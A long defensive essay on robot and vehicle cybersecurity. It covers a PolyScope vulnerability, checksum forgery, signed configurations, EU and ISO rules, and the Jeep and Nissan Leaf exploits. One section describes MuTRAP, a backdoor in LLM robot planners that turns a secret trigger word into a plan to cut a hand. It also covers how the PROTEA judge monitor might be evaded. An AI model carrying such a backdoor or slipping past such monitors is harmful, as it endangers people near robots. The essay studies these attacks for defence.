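Universal Robots disclosed a critical flaw in PolyScope 5, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in its advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (11 May 2026). An attacker who can connect to a network service called the Dashboard Server can run code on the robot's operating system without logging in. The attack works only if a user has enabled the service.

Version 5.25.1 fixes the problem. The first US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* (2026), wrongly gave the fixed version as 5.21.1. Anyone running version 5.22, for example, who relied on that record would have thought the robot was safe. GCVE's version of the record (2026), updated on 11 May, gives the correct number.

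Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she says the computer in the control box is a general-purpose Linux machine and warns that an attacker with full control of even one cobot may endanger people. She adds that factory networks often lack internal barriers, so an attacker who gets into one computer may be able to reach the robots.

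For people near the arm, the important question is whether an attacker could use this access to change the safety configuration. Universal Robots does not address this in the advisory, and no public source answers it. The closest answer comes from Martin Olesen, who manages software products at Universal Robots. Dodds (2026) quotes him in *Cobots vs. Hackers* as saying that independent safety functions are designed to keep the speed and force limits in place even if an attacker compromises the main controller.

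Olesen may well be right about enforcement, but IOActive's attack loosened the limits and disabled the safety planes and emergency buttons just by changing the configuration. To settle the question, the company would have to explain how the safety controller distinguishes a configuration written by an authorised person from one written by an intruder on the same Linux computer.

Reports also conflict on whether anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) lists it as "confirmed to be exploited in the wild" but names no victim, date or source. The headline of TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* refers to malware targeting the robots, but the article's summary describes only the flaw. *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated 14 May, states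 that the agency had received no reports of known public exploitation. The vulnerability tracker OffSeq (2026) still had no evidence of exploitation at the end of October, and the flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

The claim that real attacks have happened is therefore unsupported and probably wrong. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few factories would check a misbehaving robot for signs of a break-in.

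### Why a checksum stops accidents but not forgers

A simple configuration might contain three numbers: a force limit of 120, a speed limit of 250 and an unused value of 400. The checksum is their sum, 770. If a memory fault changes the force limit to 130, the sum becomes 780 and the robot detects the error. But a forger can raise the force limit to 250 and lower the unused value to 270, which keeps the sum at 770, so the robot doesn't detect the change.

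Real checksums are more complicated, but many have the same weakness. A checksum is much shorter than the file it describes, so many files must share each value. A one-kilobyte configuration file has 8,000 bits, so an average of 2⁷⁹⁶⁸ possible files share each value of a 32-bit checksum. Accidental corruption is very unlikely to turn one of these files into another, but a forger can choose one deliberately.

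With a cyclic redundancy check, a very common kind of checksum, the forger doesn't even need to search. For files of equal length, it obeys the rule:

C(x ⊕ d) = C(x) ⊕ L(d)

Here x is the original file, d marks the bits the forger flips, and ⊕ combines two bit strings so that each 1 in the second flips the matching bit in the first. L(d) is the resulting change in the checksum, which doesn't depend on the file's original contents. The forger can therefore make the dangerous change first and then calculate which harmless bits to flip to keep the checksum the same.

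Trial and error also works if the checksum is short. A four-digit hexadecimal checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a computer that tests 100,000 files a second would typically find a match in less than a second. For a 32-bit checksum, it would need about 12 hours.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 solves this part of the problem, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. However, if the general-purpose side calculates and displays the hash, an intruder with root access can load any file and make the screen show the old hash. An installer who compares the screen with the label on the control box will then see a match.

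### Better defences and their gaps

A password has a similar weakness, because it protects only against people who use the software that asks for it. ABB's controller stored its users' passwords in a disguised file that also contained the key to reading it. When Quarta and colleagues reported this, ABB replied that it was by design, since the accounts were meant more to prevent mistakes than to keep out attackers. They may be adequate for that purpose, but on a compromised computer an intruder can also record the password as an authorised person types it.

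A digital signature protects the configuration much better if the safety controller checks it. An authorised person signs the configuration with a private key that the robot never stores, and the safety controller verifies it with a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An attacker with root access could then delete or delay a new configuration but not forge one. Quarta and colleagues recommend signing configuration files and suggest that customers could sign programs with a smart card connected to the teach pendant.

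Signing configuration files does not prevent every attack. An attacker could resend an old signed file with looser limits, so each file needs a version number, and the safety controller must reject versions earlier than its current one. Each file also needs the robot's serial number, or an uncaged arm could accept a file signed for a caged one. A compromised computer could also show the engineer a force limit of 120 newtons but submit a file with a limit of 250 newtons for signing.

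A physical switch wired to the safety controller prevents remote changes as long as it is off, even if the attacker has stolen a signing key. This protection fails when people leave the switch on for convenience, as the TRITON attack showed. A switch that turns itself off after a few minutes would help, but not against an attacker who waits for a legitimate change and alters the values while the switch is on.

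The best defense against altered values is a small display that the safety controller runs itself. It shows the limits that the controller is about to enforce, and a person accepts them by pressing a button wired to the same controller. Users of Universal Robots' current arms also have to confirm a new configuration, but they see it in PolyScope, on the computer that an intruder would control. The false "motors off" message on the ABB pendant shows that such a screen can mislead the user. However, people tend to accept long lists without reading them, even on an independent display. With six joints, the position and speed limits alone could fill several screens, so the display should highlight what has changed.

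For a household robot, the maker could also build a fixed maximum into the safety controller and let users set limits only below it. A forged file could then loosen a limit only up to that maximum. This works well if the maximum is safe for everyone in the home, but it is less useful in a factory, where one model of arm may need to press gently in one job and hard in another. Changes to the limits still need guarding when the safety controller shares a chip with the robot's other software, as in the Jiao design, because new limits must still cross between partitions.

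A household robot could reasonably combine a ceiling on its force and motion limits, a signature that the safety controller checks, and a physical button for accepting changes. None of these requires expensive hardware. Managing the signing keys is the difficult part, because someone has to replace them when an owner sells the robot or a repair company closes.

### What standards and EU law require

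In 2017, Quarta and colleagues complained that no industrial robot standard explicitly dealt with cyberattacks. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. Dodds lists the relevant clause, 5.1.16 of Part 1, among the rules that new cobots should satisfy.

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding law. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. Connecting another device must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must collect evidence when someone changes its software or configuration, whether or not the change is legitimate. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. It also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software,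 which must remain available for five years after each upload.

A stored force limit is clearly safety-critical data. An ordinary checksum is hard to defend as adequate protection for it, because the law explicitly covers intentional corruption and a checksum guards only against accidental corruption.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 but leaves the choice of technical measures to makers. A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to fill in the details. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, issued a draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), in December 2025 and accepted comments until 27 February 2026. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions reports that a final draft has since gone to the national standards bodies for the last vote. If the standard passes and the EU lists it in its Official Journal, makers who follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it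 covers. Until then, they have to justify their own choice of measures.

According to Genorma's *prEN 50742*, the standard covers hardware, software and data that could affect a machine's safety, as well as malicious actions by third parties. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists logging, cryptography and security levels for safety functions among the standard's topics. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard covers a machine's interfaces to external systems but not the systems themselves. An engineer's workstation like the one in the TRITON attack might therefore fall outside the standard, while its connection to the safety controller would fall within it.

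Olesen told Dodds that Universal Robots is working towards security level 1 of the industrial standard IEC 62443-4-2 for PolyScope X, its next software platform, by 2027. Level 1, the lowest level that offers any protection, addresses casual or accidental violations. Protection against deliberate attacks begins at level 2, and IOActive's attack was deliberate and took considerable skill.

In May 2026, the EU removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

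Robots already in use will mostly stay as they are. The Regulation covers machines that reach the market after it starts to apply, and older ones only if someone substantially modifies them. The draft standard excludes machinery installed before its publication. Industrial robots last a long time, so many robot arms with older protections will still be working beside people well into the 2030s.

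## Harmful tasks that stay within force limits

An attacker who cannot loosen a robot's limits may still be able to give it a harmful task that stays within them. The protected module measures force, speed and position but has no information about what the gripper is holding or why, so it allows the same motion whether a knife in the gripper is about to cut an apple or a person's hand.

### A trigger word that changes the plan

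DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reported an experiment of this kind from Binghamton University. Normally, the robot's language model responds to a request to cut an apple with steps such as finding the apple, putting it on the cutting board and grabbing the knife. When the request contained a secret word, the model produced a plan to cut a hand instead.

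*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) considers robots that share one large language model on a central server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the shared model to that robot's work. The attacker either supplies the soft prompt's training data or gains access to its training, and links a made-up trigger word to a harmful plan. The attacker needs no access to the robot's hardware and cannot change the shared model.

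Isolation does not stop an attacker from using the robot for a harmful task that stays within its force limits, because the protected module receives the plan as an ordinary request for a permitted motion.

The researchers tested seven open models, from GPT2-Large to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with seven or eight billion parameters. When the request contained a trigger word, the attack's success rate, meaning the share of harmful steps that appeared in the plans, was between 97.3 and 100 per cent. A plan that included "find knife" and "grab knife" but left out "cut hand" would therefore still score two-thirds. Even if every missing step was "cut hand", about 92 per cent of the plans from the least affected model would have included that step.

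Without a trigger word, the harmful steps almost never appeared. The poisoned planners also did about as well as clean ones on six ordinary household tasks in a simulator. An owner who tried out the robot on everyday jobs would have no reason to suspect anything. The researchers did not test proprietary models, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on the strongest current planners.

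For the physical demonstration, the researchers fixed a Universal Robots UR5e arm to a Segway base, fitted it with a Hand-E gripper and placed a camera above the scene. The knife and the hand were both toys, so DeGeurin's headline about slicing off fingers is an overstatement. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* has one video of the real robot carrying out a harmful plan and another of a harmless one. The researchers give no success rate for the physical robot, so the high percentages apply only to planning.

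The paper does not say whether the arm's force limits were active or what their settings were. Universal Robots' arms come with a safety controller, so some limits probably applied. But the attack can still work with the limits on, because a sharp knife can injure a hand at forces they allow.

### Fifty newtons on a pad and on a blade

Pressure is force divided by area. If a robot presses on someone's hand with 50 newtons through a flat pad of 100 square millimetres, the pressure is 0.5 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). If it presses with the same force through 2 centimetres of a knife edge 0.1 millimetres wide, the contact area is only 2 square millimetres and the pressure is 25 N/mm².

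DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) limits the force of clamping a hand to 140 newtons and the pressure to between 1.9 N/mm² on the back of the hand and 3.0 N/mm² on the pad of the forefinger. Fifty newtons is well below the force limit, and the flat pad's pressure is about a quarter of the strictest pressure limit. The blade exceeds the pressure limits by a factor of 8 to 13. The limits double for a brief impact, but the blade would still exceed them at least fourfold.

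To stay within 1.9 N/mm², the blade could press with at most 3.8 newtons, which is probably too little to cut an apple. That force is also far smaller than the 25-newton tolerance on Universal Robots' force limit, so the safety controller could not reliably enforce such a low limit.

A force limit of 140 newtons is enough to keep the pressure on the back of the hand within its limit only if the contact area is at least 74 square millimetres, equivalent to a square with sides of about 9 millimetres. A padded arm easily meets this condition, but the corner of a metal bracket may not.

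Even the pressure limits are poorly suited to assessing knives. According to Fraunhofer IFF's *Head toe biomechanical thresholds protect robot operators against injuries* (2019), the pressure values are for semi-sharp contacts and the force values for blunt ones. A knife also cuts by sliding, which a pressure limit alone does not account for. A draft ISO document, *Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*, puts sliding contacts in a separate group and sets a minimum contact area of 80 square millimetres for evaluation, 40 times the area of the knife edge in this example. The calculation therefore shows that the knife is far outside the permitted range, but it can't predict how deep the cut would be.

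### How the standards treat sharp tools

Under DGUV's guidance, an application fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. The first remedy is to reduce the robot's force and speed. If the pressure is still too high, the designer has to change the equipment, for example with larger surfaces, padding or an elastic gripper. This works for a bracket with a sharp corner but not for a knife, because padding the blade would stop it from cutting.

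IBF Solutions explains that the pressure limits in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while the force limits matter most for large contact areas. The final draft of that standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has a clause on the shape and surfaces of end effectors. It also notes that a small hot metal bolt can be a harmful payload, while a large box of paper tissues can be harmless. The contact limits are in an informative annex, so they are guidance, not requirements. In *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025*, however, Robotiq, which makes the gripper used in the Binghamton experiment, describes following the annex as the industry benchmark.

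The standards leave the hazards of cutting tools to the person who designs the application. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), for example, covers the robot itself and leaves hazards such as laser cutting and machining to the application's design. The safeguard can be an ordinary fence. Robotiq's *Why I have fenced my collaborative robot* describes how a risk assessment led the company to fence one of its own cobots, and notes that a robot is much more dangerous when it handles a knife.

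This approach depends on someone knowing in advance what the robot will hold. A factory integrator usually does, but a household robot with a general-purpose gripper can pick up any knife in the kitchen. The standards don't cover that case, since ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots used around the public, and DGUV's guide excludes household robots.

### Limits that depend on the tool

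The protected module could use a different set of limits for each tool. A small module can store these limits in a table, but identifying which tool the robot is using is much harder.

An industrial arm could have a tool changer with a coded connector that the module reads to identify the tool. The Binghamton robot picked up its knife with a gripper, which provides no such signal. Weight doesn't help much either, because a 100-gram knife and a 100-gram spoon put the same load on the joints.

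A maker could put an electronic tag in the handle of an approved knife and wire a tag reader in the gripper to the protected module, but the robot could still pick up an untagged knife, scissors or broken glass. If the module treated every untagged object as sharp, even handing someone a cup would be difficult for the robot. Recognising arbitrary objects takes cameras and recognition software, which isolation is meant to keep out of the module.

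Even if a module always identified the knife, lowering the force limit would help little, as the 3.8-newton example shows. Restricting where the robot may move and who may be nearby while it holds the knife would be more useful.

### Zones and guards

A small module can easily enforce fixed zones, because it needs only the joint positions, the tool's dimensions and the stored boundaries. DGUV recommends such zones to keep a robot away from people's heads and necks. A household robot could keep a tagged knife inside a box-shaped zone above the cutting board. The blade could not then reach a hand elsewhere on the table, but it could still reach a hand holding the food in place.

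To protect that person, the module has to detect when someone is close. With a laser scanner wired to it, the module could stop the arm whenever anyone approached while the gripper held a blade. The scanner wouldn't have to distinguish a hand from an apple, because anything that entered the area would stop the arm. But the rule would fail if an attacker could falsify the scanner's readings.

This protection needs a lot of space. Suppose a person's hand moves at two metres a second and the robot's arm takes half a second to stop. The hand covers a metre in that time, so the scanner has to detect it more than a metre from the blade. In a small kitchen, nobody could cook beside the robot while it was cutting.

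A zone that moved with each person would be more practical. The robot could work next to someone as long as the blade stayed, say, 20 centimetres from their hands. But locating hands in a crowded kitchen again requires cameras and recognition software, so the zone is only as trustworthy as the general-purpose side.

Mechanical guards need no perception. The robot could drop the apple into an enclosed slicer instead of using a knife. A switch on the slicer would directly cut the blade's power whenever the lid is open, so the guard would work even if an attacker controlled the whole robot, including the protected module.

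A guard is probably the best option for a job the robot does often, but it doesn't protect anyone from the other sharp objects in the house, so the owner would also have to keep the knives locked away. Some harmful jobs involve no sharp objects. Pouring bleach into a cup takes about the same force and movement as pouring water, so no limit on force, pressure or position can prevent it.

### Checking what a plan means

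The bleach example, in which serving coffee is harmless unless the cup already contains bleach, comes from *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence by the same group. PROTEA uses a second language model to judge the planner's work. It first removes irrelevant objects from a description of the robot's surroundings. The judge then examines one step at a time, and the robot halts if the judge classifies a step as harmful. Otherwise, another call to the model updates the description, so a later step can reveal the danger in an earlier one.

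To test PROTEA, the researchers started with 750 harmless household plans and created malicious versions by inserting harmful actions. The project page gives a total of 1,438 plans. The six categories of harm are fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, loss of important items, and poisoning or contamination.

The PROTEA paper compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the model judges the whole plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that were flagged.

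| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA caught about as many malicious plans as the simpler method but raised many more false alarms, because actions such as walking towards a bin looked suspicious on their own. PROTEA did help Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, which caught only 79, 53 and 51 per cent of malicious plans when they judged whole plans. Its step-by-step method raised those rates substantially.

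False alarms would matter more in a home than in this test, where nearly half the plans were malicious. Assuming the test included all 750 original plans, PROTEA with GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 9 per cent for the simpler method. With PROTEA, a robot doing 20 harmless jobs a day would wrongly stop about four times a day, and many owners would switch PROTEA off.

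None of the six categories covers cutting a person, so the results don't show how often PROTEA would stop the Binghamton attack. "Cut hand" should be easy to catch, because the harm is explicit in the plan. Altaweel and colleagues also demonstrated a harmful plan in which a real robot with the same type of arm and gripper threw away a container of medicine. They do not report a physical trial in which PROTEA stopped the robot.

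An attack on perception would be harder to catch. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes one that inserts a malicious vision model between the planning and perception modules. If such a model gave the planner the position of a hand instead of the apple's, the plan would still read "cut apple", and a judge that checked only the plan's text would approve it. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest having another model watch video of the robot at work, but they note that this mainly detects harm and does not prevent it.

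A check on meaning cannot fit into a small protected module. PROTEA needs a trusted language model and an up-to-date description of the objects around the robot, which on a real robot comes from perception software. GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters, which would take up 60 gigabytes even at half a byte each. PROTEA also calls a model twice for each safe step, so a plan with six safe steps takes 12 calls. Engineers could not verify the language model the way they can verify a force limit, and putting it inside the module would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base.

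The judge should run outside the module and be able to reject a plan but never loosen a limit. It should also be a different model from the planner, trained on separate data, so that one poisoned dataset cannot compromise both. PROTEA's step-by-step method has an advantage over its simpler method because its prompt contains the current action, the surroundings and the earlier actions but not the user's request, so a trigger word in the request would not normally reach the judge. The simpler method's prompt includes the task's name and description, which could contain the trigger.

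## The 2015 Jeep attack from the entertainment unit to steering and brakes

Checking a robot's plans achieves little if an attacker can bypass the planner and command the motors directly. In the best-documented attack of this kind, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment unit in 2015 and used it to turn the steering wheel and disable the brakes.

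In 2010, researchers at two American universities showed that someone who could put messages on a car's internal network could stop the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker would have to be inside the car, and could then simply cut a cable. The researchers carried out the attack remotely a year later, but did not name the car or publish the details. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) named the car they attacked, a Jeep, and published the details of their remote attack.

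Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek compared the designs of many vehicles before choosing the Jeep, which was not typical. It was one of three that combined many entry points for an attacker, a simple network and many computer-controlled functions.

### Two chips between the internet and the brakes

A car has dozens of control units, small computers that run parts such as the brakes, power steering and engine. They exchange messages over CAN, which the magazine ;login: (2015) describes as a broadcast network. A message has an identifier and a few bytes of data but no sender's address, so the steering unit can't distinguish a command sent by the parking system from one sent by the radio.

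The Jeep had two of these networks, one mainly for driving and the other for comforts such as seats and air conditioning. The entertainment unit was connected to both.

| Part of the Jeep | What it does | What stood in an attacker's way |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment computer | Runs the screen, music and internet connection | Very little: one network service took commands without a login |
| Linking chip | Sends and receives messages on both vehicle networks | The entertainment computer could not send vehicle messages itself, but it could replace the chip's firmware |
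| Control units | Run the brakes, steering and engine | Most ignored diagnostic commands above 5 to 10 miles an hour, and some reacted to conflicting messages |

The Jeep therefore had a boundary between its general-purpose side and its actuators. But the entertainment computer also installed the linking chip's firmware updates, and the chip did not check them for a cryptographic signature. Updates normally came from a USB stick, though the researchers found a way to install one without it. Their modified firmware passed on any message from the entertainment computer, so an attacker on that computer could reach every control unit on both networks.

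ABB's industrial arm had the same weakness as the Jeep. Its axis computer was supposed to guard against the main computer, but it loaded unsigned software from that computer.

Valasek and Miller spent several weeks working out the linking chip's firmware, but after that they could attack the car without physical access to it. The car's internet connection ran over Sprint's mobile network, and any Sprint device in the country could reach it. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the Jeep in St Louis.

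### Which physical effects worked, and at what speed

Control units exchange normal messages all the time, while mechanics use diagnostic messages. Diagnostic messages are more powerful, so most units ignore them above roughly 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h).

| Effect | Type of message | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Operated the turn signals and door locks, and changed the rev counter | Normal | No speed limit reported |
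| Cut off a fuel injector to stop the engine | Diagnostic | Low speed only |
| Disabled the brakes | Diagnostic | Low speed only, but with the car moving |
| Turned the steering wheel | Diagnostic, then normal | Low speed only |
| Tried to trigger automatic braking | Normal | Failed, but switched off collision prevention |

The speed check greatly reduced the danger, but a car travelling at 10 miles an hour without brakes still rolls nine metres in two seconds, which is far enough to hit someone in a car park. Valasek and Miller also noted that the check might fail if an attacker could forge the speed reading it relied on.

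The Jeep also checked for conflicting messages. When the researchers sent a forged command to brake, the real collision-prevention unit was still sending messages not to brake. A Toyota Prius they had tested earlier acted on whichever message arrived more often, so they could make it brake by flooding the network with forged commands. The Jeep's brake unit instead detected the conflict and turned collision prevention off. This stopped an attacker from slamming on the brakes but let the attacker disable a safety function, presumably at any speed, since doing so took only normal messages.

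The Jeep's parking assistance also shut down when messages conflicted. To control the steering, the researchers first put the parking unit into diagnostic mode, which stopped it from sending its own messages, so the steering unit received only the forged ones. Each forged message needed a correct one-byte checksum, and the researchers found the formula in the parking unit's firmware.

The steering unit took commands from the network because features such as automatic parking and lane keeping needed to turn the wheel. Valasek and Miller point out that new features like these make new attacks possible. A robot has far more such features because a computer controls its every movement.

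Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes a test drive for Wired magazine in which the two researchers cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, wrote that the cars' safety systems "mitigate, but do not completely prevent" such attacks.

### A recall of 1.4 million vehicles

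In October 2014, Valasek and Miller told the maker, Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA), about the exposed network service. FCA released a software update on 16 July 2015 and began a recall a week later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), FCA's filing with the US road safety regulator, lists 1,416,903 vehicles, including Ram pickups and several Dodge and Chrysler models.

FCA mailed owners a USB drive with the update, and dealers would also install it for free. Sprint blocked the route the attack had used, on 22 July according to FCA and 24 July according to the researchers. FCA estimated that the remaining risk was limited to a range of about 30 metres and to the 3 per cent of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot.

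In the same filing, FCA declined to call the flaw a defect and stated that exploiting it required physical access to a vehicle. The researchers did need physical access to develop the attack, but the finished attack worked remotely on cars they had never touched. When the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the recall, it listed only the researchers' demonstration and no crashes or injuries.

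By July 2017, 1,397,612 recalled vehicles, or 98.6 per cent, had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). This is an excellent result for a recall, but it took almost two years.

The update made the car reject incoming internet connections. FCA did not mention changing how the linking chip accepted firmware. If that stayed the same, an attacker who found another way into the entertainment computer could still have reached the brakes.

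### How a gateway filters messages

A gateway is a separate control unit that joins a car's networks and filters the messages that pass between them. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes it as apparently the most common protection for CAN.

The strictest kind of isolation is a one-way link. The entertainment unit can receive the car's speed, for instance to turn up the music on a motorway, but has no electrical path for sending anything back. This is very hard to defeat, but few cars could use it because drivers also use the touchscreen to control the air conditioning and other functions.

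A filtered link allows some messages through in both directions. The gateway has a fixed list of permitted identifiers for each pair of networks and drops all other messages. A stricter filter also checks the contents and frequency of messages. It might accept only cabin temperatures between 16 and 28 degrees from the entertainment unit, at most ten times a second. Messages carry no sender's address, but the gateway can filter them by the network they arrive on.

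Message authentication lets the control units do some of the checking. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. Someone without the key can't forge the code, and the counter lets the receiver detect old messages that an attacker has recorded and resent. The car industry's AUTOSAR standard includes such a scheme.

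The codes have to be short to fit into CAN messages. A 24-bit code takes three bytes, and a random guess has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need less than five hours on average to guess a code, so the receiver should also react to repeated failures.

In this kind of scheme, the same key is used to create and check codes. If the entertainment unit holds the key for checking the brake unit's speed messages, an attacker who takes over the entertainment unit can forge those messages.

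Newer networks will still need these protections. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that the core rules of the next in-vehicle network standard keep every known security weakness of the older versions, and that researchers also found seven new flaws.

Finally, the side the gateway restricts must not be able to rewrite the firmware of the gateway or of a linking chip. The chip should check the firmware's signature before installing an update and at each start-up, and it should reject older versions. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a car whose cockpit controller had a second chip that accepted old firmware, so an attacker could reintroduce flaws the maker had already fixed.

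### A Nissan Leaf with a gateway and signed firmware

The 2020 Nissan Leaf had several of the protections that the Jeep lacked, including a gateway. In *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, Evdokimov and Motspan (2025) describe how their team at the security company PCAutomotive bypassed them.

A flaw in the Bluetooth software gave the team root access to the entertainment computer. As in the Jeep, a second chip handled messages to the vehicle. This one checked its firmware's signatures during updates and at start-up, and its ordinary interface accepted only messages whose identifiers were on a list.

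The genuine firmware contained a programming error, so the team did not need to replace the firmware. An attacker could run code on the chip by sending it a malformed request. NIST's *CVE-2025-32058 Detail* (2026), the official US record of the flaw, confirms that this let an attacker send arbitrary messages on the connected network.

The gateway was the last barrier between that network and the rest of the car. CAN's standard identifiers have 11 bits, so there are 2,048 of them. The gateway let only 260 through from the entertainment unit's network to the chassis network, but 256 of those formed a single block that included the diagnostic commands. The gateway also let that block through to the driver-assistance network.

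The team could operate the door locks, mirrors, horn, wipers and lights, and turn the steering wheel through the driver-assistance unit. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that they could turn the wheel while the car was moving, but gives neither the speed nor how far the wheel turned. The team's list of commands includes none for the brakes. Nissan confirmed the flaws in January 2024 and declined to tell SecurityWeek what specific countermeasures it had taken.

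A signature proves that firmware came from the maker, but not that it handles hostile input correctly. The code that reads requests from the general-purpose side is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and it should be small enough to test exhaustively or prove correct. The Leaf's gateway may have worked as its designers intended, but its list of permitted messages was too broad. A filter that allowed requests to read fault codes but blocked movement commands would have stopped the steering attack.

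An attacker can also take over the gateway itself. *Automating Function-Level TARA* describes an attack that used a known Linux flaw to take over one car's Linux-based gateway through a physical port, then altered the firmware of the unit that controls the car's body functions.

Newer cars have similar problems. In a November 2026 study of three cars, Yanbo Xu and colleagues manipulated driver-assistance functions by compromising only the entertainment unit's operating system, according to *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026).

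Designers have good reason to assume that attackers will get into entertainment units. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) counts 297 flaws inside vehicles, 70 per cent of them in entertainment units. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company discovered criminals spreading malware to Android-based units through an automatic update service. The criminals wanted to commit advertising fraud and route internet traffic through the units, not to control the cars.

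### Why a robot cannot block its navigation software

A gateway can block every steering command from a car's radio without affecting normal driving, because the radio doesn't need to send any. A robot's navigation software has to command motion all the time, and an attacker's commands would have the same identifier as the genuine ones, so a list of permitted identifiers can't separate them.

Message authentication also helps less, because the compromised computer is the legitimate sender and would attach a valid code to every command the attacker chose. Authentication is still useful between the protected module and the motor drives, where it can stop any other device on the motor network from issuing commands.

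The protected module in a robot therefore has to filter commands by their content. It can cap speed, acceleration and force, and discard commands that arrive late. But a command to move at half a metre a second looks the same whether the robot is heading for an empty hallway or a toddler, so here too the module needs its own sensors.

Research on cars offers only partial help with this. *Harness*, a 2025 design for Android-based cars, still lets some software control the vehicle, but moves that software into a small domain that a hypervisor protects from the rest of Android. The slides from the project's talk (USENIX, 2025) exclude attacks on AI components and on remote control. That may be reasonable for a car's touchscreen, but in many robots an AI component decides where to move, so the exclusion would leave out the main threat.

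The lessons about service commands apply to robots much better. A robot does not need to recalibrate its joints, release its brakes or install motor firmware while it carries a tray. The protected module can reject such commands unless the robot is stationary and someone has pressed a physical button. The module should use its own position sensors to check that the robot is stationary.

Unlike the Jeep's brake unit, the module should also respond to conflicting commands by slowing or stopping the robot and keeping its protections on. An attacker could then stop the robot at will, but stopping a wheeled robot is usually much safer than letting it move without protection.

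Some robots, including humanoids like the Unitree G1, run their conversation and walking software on one computer, so the filter has no separate place to run. The quickest protection for the Jeeps came from Sprint, which could block the attack on every car at once because they all used its network. Few robot makers could rely on this remedy, because household robots mostly connect through their owners' Wi-Fi.

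## The Unitree G1, with conversation and walking software on one computer

The G1 is a walking humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. According to MYBOTSHOP's *G1 User Manual*, a reseller's guide, it is 1.27 metres tall, weighs 35 kilograms and has up to 43 degrees of freedom across all its joints. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) gives its price as $20,000 and notes that research labs and universities increasingly use it. Unitree still sells the robot, although *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that the United States had banned sales of Chinese humanoids.

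### A boundary between the owner and the maker

The EDU version, which Unitree makes for developers, has two computers. Owners can log in to one and run their own programs on it. Unitree reserves the other for locomotion, the software that balances the robot and moves its legs, and gives owners no access to it.

This arrangement lets the walking software keep running when a student's faulty program crashes the developer computer or uses up all its memory. It also keeps Unitree's control software away from competitors.

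The developer computer can still send commands across the boundary. *Unitree G1*, a guide for programmers, describes commands that make the robot stand up, start walking or enter damping mode, in which the joints resist movement without holding a position. A program can also turn Unitree's walking service back on after someone has switched it off. The robot ignores commands to stand up or go limp unless it is already in damping mode. That rule prevents accidents, but a malicious program can satisfy it by putting the robot in damping mode first.

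Unitree therefore separated the owner's software from its own. Protecting people near the robot requires separating the software that communicates with the outside world from the software that moves the legs. On the G1, both are part of Unitree's software, so this boundary does not separate them.

### What runs beside the walking software

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart and examined its Linux system for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. That system was evidently the locomotion computer, because it ran the walking control. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that tested Universal Robots' arms.

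| Function | Service | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Walking control | ai_sport | Movement of the legs and body |
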